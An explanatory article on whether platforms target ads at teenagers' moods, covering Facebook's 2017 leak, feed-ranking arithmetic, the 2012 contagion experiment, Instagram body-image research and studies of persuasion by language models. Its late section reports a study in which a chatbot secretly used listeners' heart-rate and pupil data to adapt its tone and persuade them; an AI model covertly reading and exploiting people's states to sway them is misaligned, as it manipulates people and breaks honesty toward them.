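According to B&T's *How Brands Can Tap Into Aussie & Kiwis Emotions*, Facebook and the research firm TNS Australia held 58 conversations and collected 1,200 survey responses from Australians and New Zealanders who used Facebook or Instagram, in research dating from 2016. They sorted the ways people present themselves into six styles (daring, assertive, clever, security-seeking, friendly and playful) and advised brands on how to talk to people with each style, such as by making ads for security-seeking people uncomplicated and reassuring.

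The study was, as Wynn-Williams says, a how-to for tapping into emotions, but it is very weak evidence that Facebook found fragile teenagers and sold access to them. The researchers learned about people by asking them questions, and the six styles describe how people like to come across, not how they feel at a given moment. B&T's article doesn't mention teenagers. Tom Dowuona-Hyde, who worked with creative agencies for Facebook, told the magazine that the study filled "a hole in our understanding" of why people behave as they do. That would be an odd thing to say if Facebook already tracked its users' emotions in real time, although he may not have known what other teams had.

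The patent application *Determining User Personality Characteristics from Social Networking System Communications and Characteristics* describes software that counts words in a user's written communications with other people and combines them with details from the user's profile. A trained model then estimates the user's personality characteristics. If a characteristic passes a threshold, the software stores it in the profile and uses it to help choose what content to show. The abstract mentions targeting and ranking among the possible uses.

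Facebook first applied for a patent on this method in September 2012, and the US patent office granted it (Nowak and Eckles, 2014). Wynn-Williams cites a follow-up application from June 2016, which the office granted in August 2017 (Nowak and Eckles, 2017). The two patents show that Facebook remained interested in protecting the idea, but not that it used the method.

Even if it were used, the method would estimate personality rather than mood. Wynn-Williams points to emotional stability, a trait that describes how prone someone is to worry and mood swings. A 16-year-old's score for this trait would be the same on a happy day and a miserable one. An advertiser could in theory combine this score with a timetable like the one in the 2017 presentation to target anxious people on the days when young people are least confident. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

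### What has come out since the hearing

Meta rejected Wynn-Williams's testimony. In a statement that Harvey read out, it attributed the testimony to "an employee terminated eight years ago for poor performance". According to Grassley, Meta has consistently pointed back to its 2017 statement on the teenagers. That statement makes a general denial but doesn't mention deleted photos, which nobody had raised at the time.

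Grassley asked Meta whether the text messages were accurate and whether it used ads based on emotional state, and he requested all its research on targeted ads. Meta replied in July 2025 with slides on Instagram and teenage girls that were already public, and pointed him to a policy on requests for new targeting segments, which Facebook had updated in response to the 2017 article. The company evidently thought the leak raised a question about which segments it should create, but the policy change does not show that an emotional segment ever existed. In a follow-up letter that August, Grassley, Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn noted that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages (Grassley, 2025).

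The August letter came with a draft of Facebook's *Global Youth Study* from 2014. Researchers ran a 20-minute online survey of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 in each market, and had a few participants keep diaries and give interviews. The slides give results for 12 markets, which makes about 12,000 respondents, although the senators mention only 1,000. One slide attributes young people's confidence to the need to fit in, self-assurance and validation. The study's intended audience included brands, agencies and sales staff.

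Judging by its method, the study does not contradict Facebook's claim that it offered no tools for emotional targeting, although the senators argue that it appears to. A survey about what makes people happy cannot identify which users are unhappy at a given moment. The study does show that Facebook was researching the emotional needs of people as young as 13 for advertisers three years before the leak, which makes the 2017 presentation look less like one researcher's lapse.

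In a later letter, Grassley wrote that Meta had still not fully answered his questions about teenagers and targeted ads. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), a Senate Judiciary Committee press release of 22 July, describes him as still asking for that answer. However, the numbered questions in the accompanying letter refer to a different letter, dated 14 April 2025, about Meta's treatment of whistleblowers.

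Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. Among other things, she alleges that the company sent someone to watch her at a festival in Wales. The case could bring out internal records on the 2017 episode if the court finds them relevant, but the allegations Grassley repeats concern how Meta treated her, not how it sold ads.

| Documented | Alleged | Denied or unknown |
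|---|---|---|
| Facebook analysed how young people in Australia and New Zealand express feelings, and shared the results with an advertiser | Facebook could detect feelings such as "useless" in real time and let advertisers target those moments (The Australian) | Facebook denies offering such tools and says nobody used the analysis to target ads; what the bank did with it is unknown |
| Sherman agreed in a text message that Facebook could not confirm it didn't target people by their feelings | Executives knew that the public denial was false (Wynn-Williams's book) | Meta had not disputed the messages by August 2025; what Sherman knew is unknown |
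| The 2017 presentation included a moment called "working out & losing weight" | Facebook used girls' worries about their bodies to target weight-loss ads | Whether any such campaign ran is unknown |
| No published document mentions deleted photos | Facebook treated a deleted selfie as a signal and shared it with advertisers, who could use it to sell beauty products | Meta rejects the testimony; whether deletions affected ads is unknown |
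| Facebook surveyed young people in 2014, and users in general in 2016, about identity and emotional needs | This research taught advertisers to reach people in temporary states of mind | Whether anyone linked the findings to individual users is unknown |
| Facebook obtained patents in 2014 and 2017 on inferring personality from users' writing | The patent supports the claim that emotional targeting was widespread | Whether Facebook ever used the method is unknown |
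| Facebook updated its policy on new targeting segments after the 2017 article | Facebook did not stop targeting by emotion, as far as Wynn-Williams knows | Meta has not released the research and records that Grassley requested |

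## How feed ranking responds to mood

Facebook's 2017 denial was about tools for advertisers, but most of what a teenager sees on Instagram or TikTok is non-advertising content chosen by a ranking system. That system can respond to a low mood even if nobody has tried to detect one.

### The ranking formula

For every post a user might see, the system predicts how that user will react. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

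score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted reaction, such as the chance of a like or the number of seconds the user will spend on the post. Each w is the weight the company gives that reaction, and it is negative for reactions the company wants to avoid, such as a report. Posts with high scores go near the top of the feed.

Meta and TikTok do not publish the weights in their ranking formulas, but X does. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to release such a formula, in 2023. In August 2026, X released far more of its code, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot readers doubted that X's servers run exactly the code it published, and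 outsiders have no way to check.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August release, counts about sixty predictions for each post. Suppose the girl who deleted her selfie also uses X. The table scores two posts for her using four of those predictions. The weights are from August, and the one for "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The predicted values are invented.

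| Predicted reaction | Weight | Dance clip | Break-up post, ordinary evening | Break-up post, low evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% → 0.040 | 3% → 0.015 | 3% → 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 0.3% → 0.015 | 0.3% → 0.015 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 | 6 s → 0.024 | 5 s → 0.020 | 20 s → 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.1% → −0.043 |
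| Score | | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.067 |

On an ordinary evening, the dance clip ranks well above the break-up post. On the low evening, she has already lingered on several posts about break-ups, so the model now predicts she will spend 20 seconds on the next one instead of five. That change alone moves the break-up post above the dance clip, since nothing else in the column changes. A prediction of 15 seconds would also have been enough.

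The system has detected only that she currently spends longer on such posts, which would also be true if she were looking for a monologue for drama class.

She could counter this by tapping "not interested". If the model then raised its estimate of that reaction from 0.1% to 0.15%, the break-up post would fall just below the dance clip again. But she has to tap deliberately, whereas she can linger without meaning to signal anything. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula appeared to leave out predictions of whether a user would pause while scrolling, because he thought ranking on such signals amplifies trashy content that people "can't help rubbernecking". X's current code does reward viewing time, but only a little, with twenty seconds adding as much to the score as a 16% chance of a like.

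X also changes the numbers often. According to Mick, by early December the number for a like had risen to 0.708 and the number for "not interested" had moved to −55.72.

### From one low evening to a week of sad videos

The girl's behaviour also affects which posts get scored. X's software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, and JOPR's guide explains that the software finds posts from strangers partly based on her recent activity. After an evening of break-up posts, more of them are among the candidates.

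A simplified example shows how a feed can amplify a mild preference. Suppose a video app fills each evening's feed in proportion to how long a viewer watched each kind of video the evening before. At first, 5 in every 100 videos are sad. She watches each sad video for 20 seconds and each of the others for 6, so sad videos take up 15% of her viewing time, and the next evening 15 in 100 are sad. The evening after that it is 37, and then 66, though her viewing habits have not changed.

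Real systems limit repetition. X cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value and that of a fourth to 34%, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar to others near the top. The strength of the equivalent limits on Instagram and TikTok is not public.

In this example, the feed responds to the girl's mood. If two-thirds sad videos then make her sadder, the feed also affects her mood. Or she may have been fine until the feed showed her sad videos. In each case, the result is an unhappy teenager with a gloomy feed, so we can't tell from that alone which happened. To find out, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen people and see whether their moods change, or record how people felt before their feeds adapted to them.

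### The contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the result of a one-week test in January 2012 in which Facebook changed people's feeds at random. The test covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. The paper mentions no age limit, so the sample may include users as young as 13.

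Unlike ordinary ranking, this experiment sorted posts by emotion. The word-counting program LIWC marked a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. About 47% of posts counted as positive and 22% as negative. Each time users in one group loaded their feed, every positive post from their friends had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld. Facebook withheld negative posts from a second group in the same way. Each group had its own control group, from which Facebook withheld a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

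| | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was one fewer positive word in every thousand a person wrote. That is a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. Van Ryn (2014), in *Facebook emotions can be 'viral' but aren't very contagious, study finds*, called the emotional effects tiny. Kramer and colleagues agreed that the effects were small but argued that they still mattered, because on a network of Facebook's size even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

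The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. This counts against the idea that a platform always gains from a more negative feed.

Because Facebook assigned users at random, the change in the feed caused the change in their writing. Whether it changed their moods is much less certain, since nobody asked them how they felt. Kross and colleagues later found that emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts did not predict how they said they felt. Kramer and colleagues argued that imitation could not explain everything, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But people may keep good news to themselves out of tact when their friends all seem to be having a bad week, which would lower their count of positive words without any change in how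 they felt.

The paper is better known for the argument over consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its ethics programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A month after publication, the journal printed *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. The editors stood by their decision to publish, but were concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

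### Five points for an angry face

Facebook's emoji reactions, which include a sad face and an angry one, are the nearest thing a feed has to mood labels that users apply themselves. The company's ranking already gave them more weight than likes in 2017, and the next year a major overhaul built them into a new points system. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described the overhaul from internal documents. Facebook wanted its News Feed to produce "meaningful social interactions", and measured them in points:

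- a like earned 1 point
- a reaction, or a reshare without text, earned 5
- a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes would score 100 points, while one with 40 likes, 20 angry faces and 10 long, furious comments would score 440.

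Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for well-being, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. According to staff documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, although people spent less time on Facebook.

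The company's own researchers then found that publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% to 80% negative. The ranking therefore altered the emotional tone of the feed partly by altering what people published, an effect that an experiment on one user's feed would miss. Many users whom Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse, but this was a complaint about quality. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz quote include no measurement of whether readers became angrier.

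Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that a team worked to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped ranking civic and health posts higher for being likely to be shared. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced interactions. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

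### What readers of ranked feeds feel

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, much like the non-personalised feed that European law requires the largest platforms to offer. Participants then rated all the tweets, in random order, for the emotions the writer expressed and the emotions they felt themselves.

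| Emotion | Expressed by writers | Felt by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |

The figures show how much higher the ranked tweets scored than the recent ones, in standard deviations. Readers of the ranked tweets also felt 0.12 standard deviations happier. The researchers had expected this, but they had also expected readers to feel less angry, sad or anxious, and were wrong about that. They had reasoned that a platform tests its ranking for how well it brings users back.

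Participants liked the ranked tweets only slightly better than the recent ones (0.06), and they liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). A third feed, built from the tweets participants said they wanted to see, reduced anger, sadness and anxiety and increased happiness. It was also more one-sided, because it dropped many tweets from the reader's political opponents.

These results are the best evidence here that a ranked feed can affect feelings as well as words, since the same people rated both sets of tweets. The effects on sadness are small and concern the moment of reading a tweet, so they don't show that anyone stayed sad. Milli and colleagues point to earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards their political opponents. The study didn't test whether the feed becomes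 gloomier for someone who is already low. All participants were adults, and the paper includes no response from Twitter.

Feed ranking may respond to upset users by showing them more of what upset them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted from among those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). Replies are a likely reason, because people often reply to posts they object to and the software treats those replies as interest. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

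Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts matched Republicans' values slightly. They measured values and politics, not mood. Still, the same loop could affect a 15-year-old who comments "please stop posting this" under a video about self-harm, because the comment can count in favour of showing them more videos like it.

Companies could ask people how a feed makes them feel and rank on the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, argues that signals other than engagement, such as survey answers, have much unrealised potential for platforms and society, but that the data are scarce and often poor. Someone who watches 300 videos in an evening may answer one survey question a month.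 X's code also contains a rule, switched off in December according to Mick, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attract unusually many reposts or link clicks. X calls the rule "negativity", although it counts clicks and reposts without analysing what a post is about.

### Teenagers' feeds on Instagram

Meta's researchers compared the feeds of teenagers who feel bad about their bodies with those of other teenagers in an internal study, which Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* described in October 2025. During the 2023–24 school year, the researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether, and how often, Instagram left them feeling bad about their bodies. They also manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers saw over three months.

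The 223 who often felt bad saw more of what Meta calls "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which made up 10.5% of the posts they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This broad category includes posts that judge body types or deal with disordered eating, but also posts that prominently display chests, buttocks or thighs, so a swimwear photo might count. Meta's rules allow this material, though the company's advisers on eating disorders have urged Meta to show teenagers less of it. A wider group of posts, including those about suffering, cruelty and risky behaviour, made up 27% of what the 223 saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

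The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking such posts out. The survey question was also about how teenagers felt after using Instagram, so it did not simply identify those who were already vulnerable. A girl with no particular worries who happened to see many posts about thighs might well have ended up in the group of 223 because of them. The threefold difference would therefore be expected whether the feed followed body dissatisfaction, caused it, or did both.

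Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. That is plausible if profiling means predicting what someone will watch. There is little sign that Instagram identified the teenagers as unhappy or even identified the posts as harmful. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. A ranking system can show people more of the kinds of posts they linger on without any label for what the posts contain.

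Stone, by then speaking for Meta, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows teenagers on Instagram since July 2025 and planned to bring what minors see in line with PG-13 film standards. A month earlier, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and four nonprofit groups had called Instagram's protections for teenagers "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025).

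Meta could settle much of the question about cause by showing randomly chosen teenagers fewer of these posts for three months, with their consent and their parents', and asking all of them how they feel before and after. It ran a technically similar experiment on 689,003 people in 2012 without asking for their consent.

### Test accounts

Outsiders can alter the feeds of consenting volunteers, for example with a browser extension, but it is simpler to open their own accounts. A tester registers an account with a teenager's age, uses it to search for or follow certain things, and records what the platform recommends. In *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project with the campaign group Reset, Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to test accounts that showed an interest in getting thin. Many of the recommended accounts openly promoted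 anorexia or bulimia and listed goal weights as low as 77 pounds (35 kg). Instagram recommended them to both teenage and adult test accounts, although it says it removes posts that encourage these illnesses.

A test account has no mood, so the feed can only be responding to its behaviour. These tests can therefore show that a few actions are enough to bring up harmful material, without a diagnosis or a sad caption. They cannot show whether the recommendations would make a real girl ill, or how many real girls receive them. Companies can also object that few people focus on one subject as narrowly as a test account does, since most teenagers who look up diets also watch football and their cousins' holiday videos. However, a distressed teenager might focus almost that narrowly for an evening, and the crude example above needed only a few evenings.

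TikTok would be particularly easy to test this way. According to a December 2021 report that Milli and colleagues cite, its system predicted how long a user would watch each video, as well as likes and comments. A tester could steer an account's feed just by letting some videos play, without searching, following or liking anything.

### Ads inside the feed

Platforms place ads among the posts, so whatever ranking does to the feed also affects the advertising.

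The most direct effect is on the ad auction. In the earlier example, half an hour of videos about skin and weight helped the concealer ad beat the one for a game. The ranking system picked most of those videos because the user had lingered on the first few. A feed that follows her mood thus produces the behaviour that the ad system uses for its forecast.

Lingering on each item reduces the number of ads a user sees in a given time. Suppose every fifth item is an ad. In 30 minutes at 6 seconds per item, she sees 300 items, 60 of them ads. At 20 seconds per item, she sees 90 items and 18 ads, and would need 100 minutes to see 60. So lingering pays the platform only if it keeps her in the app much longer, brings her back the next day, or makes each ad worth more. In 2018, Facebook accepted a drop in time spent while daily use mostly improved.

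Advertisers often don't want to appear beside distressing posts. X lists "brand safety signals" among the data its feed software collects about each post. According to JOPR, the software sorts ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands, then rearranges them so that ads sit only next to safe ones. If it classed a post about self-harm as unsafe, the concealer ad would move a few places down, next to something more cheerful. The brand would avoid an embarrassing screenshot, but the girl would still see the post and the ad within a minute.

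Meta's 2023 rule that advertisers can select teenagers only by age and location does little to change this. Even if Meta applies the same limits to its own predictions about ads, they do not cover the ranking of ordinary posts, which can still use how long she lingers on each one. A concealer ad chosen only by her age and location can therefore still appear after a dozen videos about bad skin.

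## What mood-based advertising does to buyers and to minors

Suppose a platform did show the girl the concealer ad because it inferred that she felt bad. Anyone who says this harmed her is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected her mood | Comparing its estimates with teenagers' own reports | Moderate for adults' depression over months, weak for a single evening, very little from teenagers |
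| The platform matched the ad to that mood | Delivery records in which the mood signal changed the choice of ad | A plausible mechanism and one known presentation to a bank about young people's moods in general, but no public record of a matched ad |
| The match changed what she did | A trial that chooses ads by mood for some users, picked at random, and ignores mood for the rest | Indirect, from laboratory studies of sadness and field studies of personality |
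| The change hurt her | Following teenagers who saw such ads and similar teenagers who did not | Short experiments on food and body image, and mostly surveys for other products |

Some harms don't depend on anyone seeing an ad. If a company has scanned someone's messages for sadness, that person has already lost some privacy.

### Sadness and spending

Much of the case that unhappy people spend more comes from laboratory experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues. In the first, *Heart strings and purse strings* (2004), students watched a film clip that made them sad, disgusted or neither, and then put a value on an unrelated object, a set of highlighter pens. Sad students would pay more for the pens than students in a neutral mood, and disgusted students would pay less. Software that scores posts only as positive or negative would count both sadness and disgust as negative.

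In *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) paid $10 each to 33 adults aged 18 to 30. Some watched a scene from the film *The Champ* in which a boy's mentor dies, then wrote about how such a loss would affect them. The others watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef and wrote about their daily activities. Everyone could then spend their own money on an insulated water bottle. They said whether they would buy it at each price from nothing to $10, in 50-cent steps. The researchers then drew one of those prices at random and held them to their answer, so nobody could gain by understating what the bottle was worth to them.

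The sad group would pay $2.11 on average and the neutral group $0.56. The researchers also counted how often each person wrote "I", "me", "my" or "myself". Among people who seldom used those words, sadness made no difference to the price they would pay. The researchers suggest that people who are both sad and self-focused feel diminished and value new possessions as a way to build themselves up. They also allow that such people may instead think less of themselves, so other things look better by contrast.

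This matters for the selfie case because a girl who has just deleted a photo of herself is probably thinking about herself. A platform could look for the combination, since counting pronouns is easy. But the study had 31 usable participants, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it.

*The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) reports a replication of the 2008 study that found a much smaller effect. The researchers showed 111 students either a sad scene from *Steel Magnolias* or a nature film, then had them choose between a water bottle and rising amounts of cash. Sad students switched to the cash at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 in the 2008 study. Half the students had popcorn and a drink during the film, to test whether a treat would weaken the effect, but it made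 no difference.

Garg and colleagues pooled their result with the one from 2004 and estimated the effect at 0.43 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.77. A stricter way of pooling gave almost the same estimate but fell just short of statistical significance. They called for much larger tests by several laboratories. Lerner took part in all three studies, so independent replications would be even more useful.

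Even if the effect is real, an advertiser who had to infer sadness would gain little from it. In the replication, sad students valued the bottle 20% more highly. In the hypothetical list from the accuracy calculations, about 16% of the flagged teenagers were in low mood, compared with 5% of all teenagers. If every teenager in low mood would pay 20% more, the flagged group would pay about 2% more on average than teenagers in general. The experiments also contained no advertising, so they don't show that ads work better on sad people.

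### Ads matched to personality

The best-known field test of psychological targeting is in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). It reached over 3.5 million people according to the abstract, and the totals for its three campaigns add up to about 3.75 million.

Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interests. They used a database of people who had shared their Likes and taken a personality test to find Likes typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh". They then bought ads for a British beauty retailer, aimed them at women with one kind of Like or the other, and showed each group both ads written for introverts and ads written for extraverts.

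| Ad written for | Women with Likes typical of | Women reached | Purchases | Ad cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | £7.80 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 791,270 | 90 | £10.41 |
| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | £8.32 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 762,218 | 62 | £15.93 |

Matched ads led to 238 purchases and mismatched ads to 152, so the odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high with matched ads. That is a large improvement for the retailer, but it amounts to one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women who saw a matched ad. Matching made no difference to clicks, so the whole effect came from what women did after they clicked.

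The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the preference for novelty over convention. People who saw an ad matched to their level of openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw a mismatched ad, and the difference came mainly from people low in openness.

The third advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverts. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", while the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" and is the only one of these ads that reads like an appeal to a mood. The tailored ad raised the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%, but there was no extraverted audience to compare with, so part of the increase may have come from its being a better ad for everybody.

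### Who saw which ad

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study advertising experiments, objected that Facebook does not assign people to ads at random. It can show two ads to different kinds of people within the same audience, so a difference in sales may come from the people instead of the ads' wording.

The researchers' design guards against part of this. Comparing all four groups would account for introverts buying more beauty products in general, or for one ad working better on everyone. It would not account for the ad system reaching keener buyers specifically when the ad matched the audience. That could happen if, say, the system used a few early purchases by introverts to decide where to send the introvert ad.

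Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, but their published numbers leave some room for doubt. In the crossword campaign, the matched ad reached 18,210 people in the audience low in openness, while the mismatched ad reached 8,926. Facebook was evidently treating the two ads differently, although this doesn't prove that it showed them to different kinds of people. In the beauty campaign, the four groups were similar in size, but that doesn't show whether they contained similar kinds of people.

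In a separate exchange, Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refute the case for psychological targeting, and Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Matching an ad to personality probably helps somewhat, but these campaigns cannot establish by how much.

The three campaigns targeted people by personality, not mood. None of them compared the same person's responses at different times, so their results don't show whether an ad works better on a shy woman's bad days.

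### Field tests of moods and moments

A platform could test mood targeting directly by estimating users' moods, letting the estimates influence the ad auction for a random half of them, and comparing what the two halves bought. No platform has published such a test. The closest public results are about the emotional content of a page, the weather and the timing of ads.

*The New York Times* began selling ads in February 2018 based on the emotions a story might evoke. Digiday's *The New York Times bets on the ad pendulum swinging back* reports that dozens of these campaigns raised click-through rates by an average of 40% over a control. The figure comes from the company selling the ads. Stories that evoke the same emotion may also share a subject or a readership, and either could account for the extra clicks. By late 2025, the newspaper's system had expanded to 42 emotions and 10 motivations,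 according to MediaPost.

An ad may do better when its emotion contrasts with its surroundings. In a field experiment run with VDO.AI, a company that serves video ads, viewers engaged more with ads whose emotional content clashed with the video. The researchers found some signs that the contrast caught people's attention. If that holds more widely, a cheerful ad would do better than a sad one after a sad video.

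*Sunny, Rainy, and Cloudy with a Chance of Mobile Promotion Effectiveness* analyzes field data on promotions sent to more than six million mobile users. Compared with cloudy weather, people bought more and faster in sunshine, and less and more slowly in rain. Weather is a rough proxy for mood, since rain also keeps people indoors and changes what they need. But if sunshine increases sales partly by cheering people up, this result points the opposite way from the sadness experiments. Both can be right, because the experiments measured how much someone would pay for an object in front of her, while the field data measured whether people responded to a promotion on their phones.

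*AdverTiming Matters* (Saha, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined when to show an ad. Four of the seven researchers worked at Snap, which owns Snapchat. Using the records of 100,000 Snapchat users, they found that people watched ads more fully and clicked more when the ads came at times that suited their habits. Users' activity at that moment, such as how long they had been in the app, also mattered. The researchers did not randomise the timing or measure mood, but they showed that a platform can profit from knowing something about a person's current state without knowing how she feels.

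Whether unhappy people buy more or less matters less to a platform than to a psychologist, because a delivery system that learns from purchases would adjust either way. For each product, it would show unhappy users more ads if they bought more and fewer if they bought less.

### Persuasion by language models

Until recently, writing a separate ad for each type of person cost too much, but language models have nearly removed that cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored messages did.

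Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from tailoring and how much from good writing. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on both sides. In one, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model out-argued human opponents in roughly two-thirds of debates when it had basic facts about them. Others found only modest gains from tailoring once the generic message was well written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise describes earlier results on customised political messages as muted and conditional.

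In the first of two experiments, Meguellati and colleagues asked 400 people whose personalities had been measured to compare ads by a language model with ads by human experts. All the ads were written for people high in openness or in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Preferences split almost evenly, 51.1% to 48.9%. This shows that a model can replace the copywriter, but not that tailoring works, because both sets of ads were tailored.

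In the second experiment, with 800 people, the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority or to what everyone else is doing. Participants preferred the model's ads by 59.1% to 40.9%, even though they liked an ad less when they correctly guessed that AI had made it. They only picked the ad they preferred, so the experiment didn't measure purchases.

There is less evidence from actual customers. MIT IDE's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 21,000 consumers. An Indian retailer of eco-friendly products sent customers WhatsApp ads in which an AI-generated avatar spoke a personalised script. MIT IDE reports that these ads had a click-through rate 9.4% higher than personalised picture ads and 6.5% higher than a video that was the same for everyone.

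*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to mood targeting, though it did not involve selling anything. In it, 24 adults wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. Participants did not learn this until halfway through.

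Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. After they knew, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, but the secret conversations always came first, so tiredness or familiarity could explain part of the change. Over all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it.

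The result is striking for such a small study, but it does not show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. The ordinary conversations lacked both the measurements and the instruction to adapt, so the advantage might come partly from telling a chatbot to think about the listener's state. Giving it another person's heartbeat data would have been a useful check. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and sounded more confident, which may be what impressed people.

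### What platforms earn from minors

The field campaigns and laboratory studies on selling mostly involved adults, but minors are also a large market. Platforms do not publish what they earn from minors. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*, estimated that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022, including more than $2 billion from advertising to children under 13.

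| Platform | Ad revenue from ages 13 to 17 | Share of US ad revenue from under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $4 billion | 16% |
| TikTok | $2 billion | 35% |
| YouTube | $1.2 billion | 27% |
| Snapchat | | 41% |

Dividing by the estimated number of users gives about $310 a year for each teenager on Instagram and about $125 for each one on TikTok. Instagram had nearly 4 million American users under 13, its minimum age.

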